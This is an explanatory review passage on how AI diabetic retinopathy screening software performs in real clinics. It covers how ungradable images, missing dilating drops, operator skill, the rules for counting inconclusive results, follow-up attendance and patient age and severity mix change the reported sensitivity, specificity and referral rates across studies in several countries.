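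The evidence is better for other scanning cameras. Two British studies reviewed by Ghatge and Scanlon, with about 2,500 patients in total, found ungradable rates without drops of 3.3%, 4.2% and 5.1% for three different models. The lowest of these is below the rate for conventional photography with drops in Gloucestershire. If 5.1% held across England, the number of people needing drops would fall from 2.6 million a year to about 133,000. Scanlon led both studies, and his department has received research grants from the makers of these cameras. The results also come from routine clinics in Gloucestershire, where most people are white. A further study is testing whether the cameras work as well in people of Asian and Afro-Caribbean background.

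A camera whose pictures are rejected less often can still show less detail. In 2010, graders using an early wide-field scanning camera found microaneurysms in 79.2% of the cases where an examination had found them, compared with 95.9% using ordinary single-view photographs. The researchers attributed the difference to the scanner's lower resolution, which has since improved.

### How many views

The standard 45-degree photograph covers only part of the retina and misses disease outside that area. A second photograph centred on the optic disc covers more of the retina and gives the grader another look at the macula. The 2018 meta-analysis, whose results Hookway and colleagues reproduce, pooled studies of undilated photography by number of views. Sensitivity was 78% for one view, 91% for two and 88% for more than two, but these figures came from different studies with different patients. A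 small American study took three undilated views of each eye and found sensitivities of 88% with one view, 94% with two and 100% with all three. Taking more photographs also raises the chance that at least one is usable.

A site that takes one view therefore gives its software less information than a site that takes two, even if both use the same camera. When human graders see more views than the software does, as happened in India, the test puts the software at a disadvantage.

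### One algorithm at twenty sites in India

Nunez do Rio and colleagues tested VISUHEALTH-AI DR, an algorithm sold by Zeiss, in India under harder conditions than those it was developed under. The Singapore Eye Research Institute had developed it on photographs of dilated eyes. For the Indian study, field workers with little training went from house to house in 20 areas and photographed people with diabetes through undilated pupils, using a handheld Zeiss camera. The evaluation covered 20,489 eyes of 11,199 people.

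The software sorted each eye as referable retinopathy, no referable retinopathy, or ungradable. Eyes with referable retinopathy and ungradable eyes needed a hospital visit. Trained graders sorted the eyes the same way to provide the reference standard, and senior ophthalmologists settled disagreements. Against that standard, the software had a sensitivity of 72.1% and a specificity of 85.7% for eyes that needed a hospital visit. Its sensitivity for referable retinopathy alone was lower, at 62.7%, and fewer than a third of the eyes it flagged for retinopathy had referable disease.

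Graders found referable disease in 772 eyes and could not read the pictures of another 3,283, so about four out of five eyes that needed a hospital visit did so because of picture quality. The 72.1% therefore mostly measures how well the software and the graders agreed on which pictures were too poor to use.

Across the sites, sensitivity for a hospital visit ranged from 50.0% to 98.3% and specificity from 68.1% to 94.8%. The share of eyes that graders could not read ranged from 1.5% to 38.8%, and it was above 30% at three sites. The study's published figures also allow a calculation of how many eyes the software rejected at each site. Here are six of them:

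| Site | Ungradable to the graders | Rejected by the software | Sensitivity, hospital visit | Specificity, hospital visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 32.9% | 98.3% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 11.2% | 10.2% | 78.5% | 94.8% |
| 15 | 17.9% | 10.6% | 50.0% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 36.5% | 48.8% | 85.1% | 68.1% |
| 10 | 38.8% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 89.7% |
| All 20 sites | 16.0% | 17.8% | 72.1% | 85.7% |

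The overall rejection rates were close, at 16.0% and 17.8%, but the software and the graders disagreed widely at individual sites, in both directions. At site 1 the software rejected a third of the eyes, more than three times as many as the graders. It caught nearly every eye that needed a hospital visit but also referred 29% of the eyes that did not. At site 10 the software accepted more than half of the eyes that the graders could not read, and its sensitivity was 54.5%.

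The same pattern holds at almost all the sites. The software rejected more eyes than the graders did at eleven sites, and its sensitivity was above 83% at ten of them. The exception was site 20, where the software missed about three-quarters of the 92 eyes with referable retinopathy. At the other nine sites, the software rejected fewer eyes than the graders did, and its sensitivity was below 79%.

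The number of views explains part of this. The software read only pictures centred on the macula, as its instructions require, while the graders had every picture of the eye. If one photograph was unreadable, a grader might still manage with another, so the software would reject more eyes. Nunez do Rio and colleagues call their results a worst case for this reason. Extra views can't explain why the software accepted eyes at nine sites that graders with more pictures could not read. The quality check there seems to have been too lenient for handheld, undilated photographs. The software also needed only one acceptable picture to clear an eye, even if the others were bad.

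The researchers suspect that the photography affected the results more than the patients' characteristics did. Specificity fell with age, from 89.2% at ages 41 to 60 to 74.6% over 70, as expected from cataract and small pupils. Detection of referable retinopathy also got worse with age but not with poorer eyesight, which they take as a sign that the field workers' technical difficulties mattered more. They had no dilated or table-top pictures of the same people, so the study can't separate the effects of the camera, the lack of dilating drops, the operators and the single view. They advise manufacturers to train their algorithms on pictures from programmes like this one.

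### Rooms, operators and retakes

The best-documented case of an image-quality check conflicting with conditions in ordinary clinics comes from Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used a Google system in eleven clinics. They found a conflict between the picture quality the software required and what under-resourced clinics could deliver. Retinal Physician reports that the software rejected 8% to 39% of images, and mentions poor lighting and limited internet connections.

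Pupils widen in the dark, so darkening the room can partly replace dilating drops. In the two smaller before-and-after studies above, the teams used closely related Canon cameras, but the Brazilian team worked in a dark room and the Iranian team in ordinary light. Before drops, 14.8% of the Brazilian images were ungradable, compared with 38.1% or 50.3% of the Iranian images, depending on the grader. The Iranian patients probably had darker eyes, so lighting is unlikely to be the only cause of the difference.

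Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, then ran the system live on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For vision-threatening disease, it had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists who checked the same images. Yet 31.5% of patients were referred, because the referral rule covered poor eyesight and ungradable images as well as retinopathy and macular oedema.

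A group at Temple University in Philadelphia compared AI screening at nine primary care sites and two ophthalmology clinics. According to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*, 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from the eye clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while a trained ophthalmic photographer took them in the eye clinics. Some of the primary care images showed an eyelid or the curtains. Every operator had been trained on the camera, but Madelyn Class, the medical student who led the study, concluded that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested. Pupil dilation may also have differed, because eye clinics dilate pupils routinely. More-than-mild retinopathy was also more common among patients at the eye clinics (24%) than in primary care (13%).

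Beginners can do much better than 42.5%. In the IDx-DR trial, practice staff with four hours of training ended with about 4% of people ungradable. According to the retake record published by Abràmoff and colleagues, the first pictures failed for roughly 320 of the 852 people. Retakes without drops produced gradable pictures for about 95 of them. Retakes after drops did so for about 195 more, five in six of them on the first attempt after dilation, which left the 4%. Without drops, the ungradable rate would have been about 27%, close to the rate in Scotland before drops. Retakes without drops were tried first and succeeded on the easier eyes, so the figures understate what drops could have done alone. They suggest that dilation did more than retakes to keep Atlanta's ungradable rate down, although the trial's operators had the software's instant feedback and Atlanta's did not.

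Practice also seems to help. Hookway and colleagues describe an Italian study of 33 diabetes clinics in which those that saw more patients had fewer low-quality undilated images. A small clinic that photographs a few patients a week may never build up the skill, whatever its initial training.

### Undilated cameras in the field, 2026

Two recent field studies show how much the patients and the drops matter when the camera is portable. *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Dias, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes the screening of 38 residents of a shelter for older people in São Paulo. Nursing staff, medical students and doctors, none of them eye specialists, took the photographs with a portable camera and no drops, after training from an ophthalmologist. The residents' average age was 72, and cloudiness in the eye made 22 of the 76 eyes (29%)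 ungradable. Xue's Chinese patients were nearly as old, 67 on average, but most were given drops and an ophthalmologist was on hand. Only 3.0% of their eyes were excluded for poor image quality.

In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested a smartphone-based camera on general outpatients at a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. Nobody got dilating drops at the screening visit. The software checked the quality of each picture immediately, and the optometrist made up to two more attempts if the picture was not good enough. Of 1,589 adults, 232 had eyes that could not be photographed well enough, mostly because of dense cataract, and another 159 had no eye that the graders could read, together about a quarter of the adults. Among the remaining 1,198, the software had a specificity of 99.7% and found 10 of the 11 people with referable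 disease.

Those 1,198 people were 43 years old on average, and only 52 of them had known diabetes. The accuracy figures exclude another 28 people with known diabetes, who were among the 159 without a readable eye. Those 28 made up 35% of the patients with known diabetes whose eyes the optometrists had photographed.

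## What happens to patients whose images cannot be read

The accuracy figures from Monrovia exclude everyone whose images the graders could not read. In Seattle and Atlanta, Lee and colleagues included these patients and counted a visit with unreadable images as one that needed referral. This choice can change a study's published sensitivity by 40 percentage points, even when the software and images are the same.

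### Three ways to count the same patients

Researchers can leave patients whose images cannot be read out of the calculation, so that the result describes how well the software reads the images it accepts. They can count these patients as referred, since international guidelines tell clinics to refer them. Or they can count them as missed, because a patient with disease whose test gives no result still has undetected disease.

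Leaving these patients out is common well beyond eye screening. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, cite a figure of 40% for studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries. They also report that only about a third of the diagnostic studies in one large sample properly explained what happened to inconclusive results. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, had already warned that such gaps mislead readers about a test's accuracy and usefulness.

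Measuring the size of the effect requires knowing whether the people with failed photographs had the disease. Most studies lack this information because their reference standard is itself a reading of photographs. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) includes it. The study, run from Greifswald in north-east Germany, covered 1,716 patients of a specialist heart and diabetes centre. On average, the patients were 50 years old and had had diabetes for 17 years, and about half had type 1. Trained staff who were not doctors photographed their eyes without dilating drops. As the reference standard, an ophthalmologist examined every patient through dilated pupils within seven days. This examination was not fully independent of the photographs, since the ophthalmologist could look at them when they existed.

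The researchers ran two programs on the photographs, IDx-DR and a Dutch product called RetCAD. Staff could not get any picture of 98 patients, and another 35 lacked the four pictures that IDx-DR needs. IDx-DR rejected the pictures of another 438 for poor quality, which left 1,145 patients with an IDx-DR result and 571 without one.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, advises researchers to give inconclusive results a row of their own instead of squeezing them into the usual table of positives and negatives. The published percentages and totals from Greifswald are enough to fill in such a table:

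| IDx-DR result | More than mild disease | No or mild disease | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 165 | 164 | 329 |
| Cleared | 18 | 798 | 816 |
| No result | 130 | 441 | 571 |
| All | 313 | 1,403 | 1,716 |

Leaving out the 571 patients whose images could not be read gives a sensitivity of 165/183, or 90.2%. Referring them all adds the 130 who have disease to those the screening picks up, which raises sensitivity to 295/313, or 94.2%. If they go home without a referral, sensitivity falls to 165/313, or 52.7%.

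Specificity moves the other way. It is 798/962, or 83.0%, when the 571 patients with unreadable images are excluded. Referring all 571 sends 441 people without referable disease to a specialist and lowers specificity to 798/1,403, or 56.9%. Sending all 571 home would raise it to 88.3%, because most of them did not need referral.

In the IDx-DR trial in American primary care, where staff could use eye drops, 10 of the 33 people who ended without a result had referable disease.

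| Patients without a result | Greifswald: sensitivity | Greifswald: specificity | US trial: sensitivity | US trial: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90.2% | 83.0% | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Referred | 94.2% | 56.9% | 88.0% | 86.3% |
| Sent home | 52.7% | 88.3% | 83.2% | 89.9% |

The counting rule hardly matters when 4% of people have unreadable images, but it matters more than anything else in the table when a third have no result. Poschkamp and colleagues compare their 52.7% with the trial's published 87.2%, which leaves out people without a result. The comparable trial figure is 83.2%, still 30 points higher than theirs. The drops probably account for much of that difference.

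For all 1,716 patients, the Greifswald paper reports a sensitivity of 52.7% and a specificity of 56.9%, which come from different rows of the table. Statisticians call this pairing "intention to diagnose". It counts a patient with unreadable images as a miss if they have the disease and as a false alarm if they don't. The figures are useful as a lower limit, but no clinic could produce both at once, because it would have to send these patients home if they had the disease and refer them if they didn't. Stahlmann and colleagues also warn that filling in missing results this way gives biased estimates.

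Patients can also lack a complete reference grading, as 40 people did in the American trial. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the software had been wrong about all of them.

Some studies define an unreadable image as disease. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the protocol for a randomised trial, classifies a patient as having "true referable DR" if the expert graders cannot read the picture. If the software reads that picture and correctly clears a healthy patient, the result counts as a missed case. This definition suits a programme that wants every doubtful case seen, but the resulting sensitivity partly measures how often the software and the graders agree about picture quality, as it did in the Indian house-to-house study.

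### How unreadable images raise the referral rate

For a clinic that refers everyone without a result, the cost shows up in the referral rate. Let u be the share of people whose images are ungradable. All of them are referred, so they contribute u. The remaining 1 − u get a result, and the share of them whom the software flags is the bottom line of the PPV formula, with p now standing for the prevalence among people with readable images. Adding the pieces gives the referral rate r:

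r = u + (1 − u)[p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)]

In Greifswald, u was 571/1,716, or 33.3%, and p was 183/1,145, or 16.0%. The part in square brackets, the share of readable patients whom the software flags, is 0.160 × 0.902 + 0.840 × 0.170, or about 28.7%. The formula then gives a referral rate of 0.333 + 0.667 × 0.287, or 52.4%, which matches the 900 referrals among 1,716 patients reported in the paper.

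If f is the part in brackets, the formula becomes r = f + u(1 − f). The referral rate therefore rises in a straight line with u. In Greifswald, each extra 10 percentage points of ungradable images adds only about 7 points of referrals, because some of those people would have been flagged anyway. Where disease is rare and the software seldom gives a false alarm, f is small and nearly every ungradable image leads to an extra referral.

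Here is the Greifswald clinic's referral rate with other sites' ungradable shares put in and everything else unchanged:

| Ungradable share | Taken from | Referrals per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 287 |
| 2.5% | Atlanta | 305 |
| 16.2% | Seattle | 403 |
| 33.3% | Greifswald | 524 |

Greifswald refers nearly twice as many patients as it would if every image were readable, and many of the extra visits are unnecessary. Half of the patients IDx-DR flagged had more than mild disease, compared with a third of all 900 referrals, which include patients whose images could not be read.

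The table holds p, Se and Sp fixed as u changes. They may vary, because a site with better pictures gets results for older patients and cloudier eyes, which are harder to read. The table also treats u as a property of the site, although u depends heavily on the software too.

### Different products reject different pictures

RetCAD examined the same Greifswald photographs as IDx-DR and marked eyes as unreadable in only 120 patients (7.0%), while IDx-DR rejected 25.5%. The two products use different rules. RetCAD accepts one to eight pictures of an eye and can work with a single eye. It scores picture quality from 0 to 100 and advises referral below 25, but still gives a disease score. An ophthalmologist separately rated a sample of the pictures, and those rated uninterpretable scored about 32 on RetCAD's scale, above the threshold of 25.

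An ophthalmologist working only from the photographs could read them for 1,217 of the 1,716 patients, leaving 29% without a reading. IDx-DR gave no result for 33%, so it was only slightly stricter than the ophthalmologist.

A clinic that used RetCAD as supplied and ignored the advice about those 120 would have referred 369 patients instead of 900. RetCAD also missed about 80 people with more than mild disease, while IDx-DR missed 18. RetCAD's disease threshold was set high for these patients, and the researchers recovered most of the missed cases by lowering it, so the looser check was not the only cause.

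In a Danish study, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026), staff at ten general practices photographed the eyes of patients with type 2 diabetes, without pupil-dilating drops, and ran the pictures through a program called RetinaLyze. An eye clinic then examined 183 of the patients using drops. RetinaLyze can return a grey result when a picture's quality is insufficient, but it never did so in this study. Two specialists who later checked the pictures judged 68 of them, or 18.6%, ungradable.

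RetinaLyze looks for red spots in the retina and gives a green result when it finds none. A blurred or dark picture shows few red spots, so it tends to come out green. In the published tables, the accuracy analysis included 62 of the ungradable pictures, and the software gave 58 of them a green result. Two of those 58 pictures were of eyes with retinopathy, one mild and one moderate.

Sensitivity for any retinopathy was 73.7% and specificity was 90.2% across all 336 pictures, compared with 80.0% and 89.0% without the ungradable ones. Krogh and colleagues had only 19 eyes with retinopathy, so the margin of error on the 73.7% sensitivity runs from 51% to 88%. They did not calculate the effect of referring the ungradable eyes, which would have raised sensitivity to 16/19 (84.2%) and lowered specificity to 230/317 (72.6%).

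The practices had two weak safeguards against poor pictures. The researchers had told staff that the software would detect them, and had also trained staff to judge quality themselves and retake bad pictures. A few staff left the judgement to the software. The camera showed each picture for two seconds, and staff had to reopen it to look longer, which the researchers suspect some did not do.

In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested three products and installed the best one at a community health centre in Punjab. Graders could not read the images of 50 of 686 eyes. The software flagged only four of those 50 as unreadable, and it accepted the images of all 21 that had a cataract.

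Other products err in the opposite direction, rejecting more pictures than human graders do. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Google's ARDA system rejected 20.9% of 4,537 patients' pictures as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 13.1%. A programme that refers every patient with a rejected picture would have had 351 more people to see with the software than with the graders. In *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model*, a study of 231 patients, the software and a human auditor both rejected one eye in six patients. The software also rejected one eye in another 11 patients whose eyes the auditor could read, and accepted two eyes that the auditor could not read.

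Whether a patient counts as ungradable also depends on how the product handles a single unreadable eye. The version of EyeArt in *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot study in Oslo, could not analyse one eye alone, so one ungradable eye made the whole patient ungradable. The researchers worked around this by uploading the good eye's pictures twice. If 10% of eyes at a site are unreadable, between 10% and 20% of patients have at least one unreadable eye, depending on how often both eyes fail together. Two sites with equally good photographs can therefore report different ungradable rates if one counts eyes and the other counts patients.

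### Strict checks and lax checks

A strict image-quality check refers more patients to a specialist unnecessarily. A lax one avoids those visits but lets the software grade images that barely show the retina, and it usually grades them as healthy because poor images hide disease more often than they mimic it. Clearing a patient on the basis of a poor image is worse than giving no result, because nobody then has a reason to look again for a year or more.

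The benefit of referring patients with unreadable images depends on how common disease is among them. In Greifswald, referring the 571 patients without a result would find 130 with more than mild disease, about one for every four visits. In the Danish practices, referring patients for the 58 unreadable pictures that the software had cleared would find two more eyes with retinopathy, or one in 29. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first counts patients and the second counts eyes, and the Danish figure includes mild disease. Even so, the difference is large enough that a software setting suited to a specialist diabetes centre could overwhelm a general practice with referrals.

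A strict image-quality check also leads to far fewer referrals when staff can act on a rejection while the patient is still there. In the American trial, staff could retake the picture or use dilating drops when IDx-DR rejected it. In Greifswald, the same product was used without drops. A clinic that won't dilate anyone has to choose between many referrals and unreliable results, while one that uses drops can also dilate the pupil and try again.

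Another way to soften the choice is to keep the quality check and the disease score separate. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2024) describes software that the public hospital service in Navarre, Spain, built to do this. One part of the program checks whether at least 80% of the retina is visible and recommends referral for any eye that fails. Another part looks for disease regardless, because a single haemorrhage visible in a bad picture is enough to call the eye referable. A low disease score from a bad picture means little, but staff can use a high one to decide whom to see first. Referral is also less of a burden there than in Greifswald, because an ophthalmologist reviews the pictures, the patient's history and the blood sugar results before deciding whether the patient has to come in.

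### People with unreadable images are different

Leaving out patients whose images cannot be read can distort results, because these patients may be more likely to have disease. At Greifswald, 22.8% of the 571 patients without an IDx-DR result had more than mild disease, compared with 16.0% of the 1,145 with one.

Most of that excess comes from a small group. RetCAD produced a score for everyone who had a photograph, so its results reveal how much disease there was among the 98 people who had none. The three groups compare as follows:

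| Greifswald patients | Number | With more than mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| No photograph at all | 98 | 46 (47%) |
| Photographed, but no IDx-DR result | 473 | 84 (18%) |
| IDx-DR result | 1,145 | 183 (16%) |

Of the 98 patients whom staff could not photograph at all, nearly half had more than mild disease, and 29 had severe disease. The paper does not explain why. One possible reason is bleeding inside the eye, which is a sign of advanced retinopathy and also blocks the camera's view. The 473 patients whose pictures the software rejected had only slightly more disease than the patients with a result. A site that reports only rejected pictures would therefore leave out the patients at highest risk, those who were never photographed.

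This pattern may be limited to a specialist centre whose patients have had diabetes for a long time. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, which covers people screened soon after diagnosis, those with ungradable images averaged 72 years old and had lower blood sugar than those with readable images. Age and cataract probably explain more of these failures than damage from diabetes does.

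The American trial left 73 people out of its accuracy analysis, 40 of them because they had no reference grading. Of the 73, 48% had a cloudy lens or one that could not be graded, compared with 10% of the people included. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of those included. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but with groups of 73 and 819, that gap is more than three standard errors.

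A cataract can make the picture unreadable and is itself a reason to see an eye specialist, so a referral can help the patient even if the retina turns out to be healthy. That visit still counts as a false alarm in accuracy figures for retinopathy.

### Referral helps only those who attend

Counting an unreadable patient as referred gives the screening credit for finding any disease that patient has. The credit is deserved only if somebody then examines the eye. Suppose a share a of the Greifswald patients without a result goes on to have that examination, and every flagged patient does too. The share of disease found is then

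(165 + 130a) / 313

This equals 94.2% when everyone attends and 52.7% when nobody does. Two of the counting rules therefore correspond to full attendance and no attendance, and a real clinic falls somewhere between them.

Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, traced 3,121 examinations at primary care clinics in Pennsylvania that had ended with advice to see an eye specialist. Within 180 days, 28.2% of the patients with unreadable images had an eye appointment, compared with 33.0% of those with readable ones. The difference could be due to chance. The researchers may also have missed some visits to eye doctors outside the health system, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

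If a is 28.2%, the Greifswald screening would find 64% of the disease, assuming every flagged patient attends. In Pennsylvania, only 37.7% of those with more than mild disease did. At both rates, about 99 of the 313 people with disease (32%) would reach an eye clinic within six months. German patients at a specialist centre may well attend more reliably, so this estimate shows the scale of the problem and does not predict what would happen there.

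Patients whose images cannot be read may never be told clearly that they need a follow-up exam. The Bronx programme described in *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* advised these patients to follow up as if it had found severe disease, and called them up to three times to arrange an appointment. In *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia*, some patients learned only from their online record that their pictures were ungradable, and some doctors ordered another photograph instead of a referral. If a small pupil or a cataract spoiled the first photograph, a second one taken without dilating drops is likely to fail too.

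Attendance was poor in smaller studies as well. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an Australian study, referred 28 people, 9 of them because their pictures were unreadable. The researchers could reach only 15 of them, and 9 of those 15 had attended. In Punjab, Duggal and colleagues referred 64 people and could confirm that 9 had gone, five of them to places with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

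Telling patients quickly seems to improve attendance. In Pennsylvania, 37.6% of patients attended when somebody contacted them on the day of the examination or the next, compared with 22.4% when the records showed no contact. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, pooled six studies and found better attendance after screening by software than after human grading, mainly, they think, because patients got their results immediately. The six studies mix routine eye examinations with specialist referrals, so the pooled figure is hard to interpret. A randomised trial in Rwanda provides clearer evidence. In that trial, 51.5% of the group screened with software attended within a month, against 39.6% of the group graded by people.

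Reminders may be less effective for patients with unreadable images, who have no finding to worry about. When Bonilla-Escobar and colleagues analysed these patients separately, the only factor clearly linked to not attending was a history of missing other medical appointments.

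## Differences in the patients a site serves

Two sites can take equally good photographs and still get different results from the same software, because their patients differ. Patients at one site may have more disease, or more advanced disease. They may be older and have cloudier eyes, or have more pigment in the retina. Most studies include too few patients to separate these effects, but one from north-east London is large enough to separate several of them.

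### Eight products on the same patients

In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight commercial products on 201,438 visits to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. South Asian patients made 39% of the visits, White patients 32% and Black patients 17%. Staff followed one protocol for the photographs, using dilating drops and taking two views of each eye. The researchers invited 25 companies and published results by product name for the eight that took part.

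The reference standard was the final human grade for the worse eye. English graders sort retinopathy into none, mild, pre-proliferative (moderate to severe) and proliferative, and separately record any maculopathy, which is diabetic damage at the macula. Pre-proliferative disease, proliferative disease and any maculopathy are referable. A product's result counted as a flag if the software found any retinopathy or could not assess the pictures. A flag on a patient with mild disease and no maculopathy therefore counted as a false positive.

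Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the false positive rate from 13.5% to 69.5%. These figures exclude the 2.8% of visits whose images the graders could not read.

### Mild and advanced cases

Sensitivity is an average over everyone with referable disease, and software finds advanced disease more easily than early disease. MONA, one of the eight products, shows how much the average depends on the mix:

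| Human grade | Share of referable visits in London | Share that MONA flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, with maculopathy | 76% | 79.9% |
| Pre-proliferative | 16% | 98.4% |
| Proliferative | 8% | 96.8% |

Weighting the last column by the middle one gives MONA's overall sensitivity of 84.2%. Now suppose a clinic that few people have attended before, where 40% of the referable cases are mild with maculopathy, 35% are pre-proliferative and 25% are proliferative. The same detection rates then give

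0.40 × 79.9 + 0.35 × 98.4 + 0.25 × 96.8 = 90.6%

MONA's sensitivity rises by more than six points even though MONA is no better at finding any grade of disease. The same change of mix would narrow the gap between the most and least sensitive of the eight products from 15 points to 9, because all eight flagged more than 95% of both advanced grades. Each product's results for advanced disease typically varied by less than 2 points across ethnicity, sex and neighbourhood deprivation, but by up to 7 points in the oldest patients.

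A site's false positive rate also depends on how many of its patients without referable disease have mild retinopathy. EyeArt flagged 26.4% of visits with no retinopathy and 84.5% of visits with mild retinopathy and a healthy macula. Mild cases made up 23% of the non-referable visits in London, so EyeArt's overall false positive rate was 39.8%. At the same flagging rates, it would be 32% if mild cases made up 10% of those visits and 50% if they made up 40%.

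Severity also complicates the comparison between Seattle and Atlanta. Of the visits with graded retinopathy, 79% were mild in Seattle and 59% in Atlanta. An algorithm that caught 70% of mild cases and all the others would find 76% of the retinopathy in Seattle and 82% in Atlanta, even if the photographs were equally good. The difference in severity can't explain EyeArt's better results in Atlanta, because EyeArt missed almost no retinopathy in readable photographs, but it may have helped the weaker algorithms there.

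### How common disease is, and whether someone has already found it

Prevalence can change a lot at a single site. Heydon, Egan and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, tested an older version of EyeArt on about 10,000 visits from each of three English programmes. One was North East London, about five years before Rudnicka's study. Graders there found referable disease at 5.4% of visits, compared with 12.2% in Rudnicka's study in 2021–22. Most of the increase was in mild retinopathy with maculopathy, which rose from 3.6% to 9.2%. Pandemic delays to screening and a change in how graders judged the macula could have contributed, but neither study tests either explanation.

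Prevalence has a large effect on predictive values. EyeArt's positive predictive value in 2021–22 was 26%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but the earlier, lower prevalence, it would have been about 13%.

A site's prevalence also depends on which patients no longer attend screening. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) tested DAIRET, the Italian version of Retmarker, on 1,051 patients at a diabetes clinic in Lodi, near Milan. The study excluded patients with known retinopathy because they were already under specialist care. An ophthalmologist found 160 mild cases, 25 moderate ones and no severe or proliferative ones.

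DAIRET flagged all 25 moderate cases and 246 people without referable disease, so its positive predictive value (PPV) was 9.2%. At London's prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 37%.

The perfect sensitivity in Lodi is based on 25 cases, and its 95% confidence interval extends down to 86.3%. The ophthalmologist also graded only retinopathy and did not assess maculopathy. In London, Retmarker did worst on mild retinopathy with maculopathy, flagging 79.5% of visits, and any such patients in Lodi counted as having no referable disease. The study could not measure how well the software finds severe disease, because the clinic had already sent those patients elsewhere. A hospital that screens people for the first time could not rely on the Lodi figures.

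### Older eyes and younger eyes

Rudnicka and colleagues attribute weaker algorithm results in the oldest patients to cataract and small pupils. Even with dilating drops, London's graders could not read the pictures at 6.8% of visits by people aged 75 and over, compared with 1.0% for people under 30. Human graders also did worse with older patients in two London programmes between 2014 and 2022, where first-stage graders referred 99.4% of active proliferative cases in patients under 30 and 91.7% in those aged 75 and over.

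Age affected the products differently. The table gives the false positive rates for two of them, MONA and Artelus's DRISTi, and the age mix of two hypothetical clinics.

| Age | Artelus, false positive rate | MONA, false positive rate | Younger clinic | Older clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 27.2% | 14.4% | 5% | 0% |
| 30 to 44 | 25.4% | 11.4% | 25% | 5% |
| 45 to 59 | 34.0% | 12.3% | 40% | 20% |
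| 60 to 74 | 49.4% | 13.7% | 25% | 40% |
| 75 and over | 66.4% | 16.9% | 5% | 35% |

Multiplying each age group's false positive rate by its share of a clinic's patients and adding the results gives the clinic's false positive rate. The same method gives sensitivity if referable disease is equally common at every age. That is roughly true in London, where prevalence ranged from 9.3% to 13.6% across age groups.

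| | Younger clinic | Older clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Artelus, false positive rate | 37% | 51% |
| Artelus, sensitivity | 87% | 88% |
| MONA, false positive rate | 13% | 14% |
| MONA, sensitivity | 86% | 82% |

For every 1,000 people without referable disease, Artelus would flag about 370 at the clinic with younger patients and 511 at the clinic with older patients, so graders would have more work at the second clinic. MONA would flag about 128 and 144, but it would miss more disease at the clinic with older patients. In London, MONA's sensitivity fell from 90.2% in patients under 30 to 76.2% in those aged 75 and over, while Artelus's rose from 79.4% to 88.9%.

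How each product handles bad pictures probably explains part of this. Artelus flagged 65% of the visits whose pictures the graders could not read. The published totals imply that MONA flagged about 36% of these visits and EyeArt about 96%. MONA's low flagging rate hurts its performance most in older patients, who have more bad pictures.

Differences in disease severity explain little of MONA's decline in older patients. Rudnicka and colleagues' *Supplementary appendix* (2025) gives the number of visits at each grade by age. Referable cases in the oldest patients were milder on average, but based on MONA's detection rate for each grade, this would lower overall detection by only about 2 points. The actual drop was 14 points, so MONA must have been worse at finding the same grade of disease in older eyes.

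Xue and colleagues examined what goes wrong in such eyes among the rural Chinese patients described earlier. Some had a tessellated retina, in which the large blood vessels of the layer underneath show through, as is more common in older people and in longer, short-sighted eyes. Where the tessellation was severe, the software found 17 of 28 eyes with early disease (61%), compared with 289 of 362 (80%) among the other eyes. Small haemorrhages and microaneurysms are hard to pick out against a pattern of vessels, and dilating the pupil did not help. The software still found all 11 cases of vision-threatening disease in these eyes.

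The few vision-threatening cases the software missed also had severe degeneration of the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. Cloudy gel hid haemorrhages, and in some pictures the software misclassified the gel as fatty deposits. The researchers recommend that an ophthalmologist examine such patients.

These results cover one product, and some of the groups are small. The results probably also understate the problem, because ophthalmologists graded the same photographs that the software read. Disease that neither detected did not count as missed.

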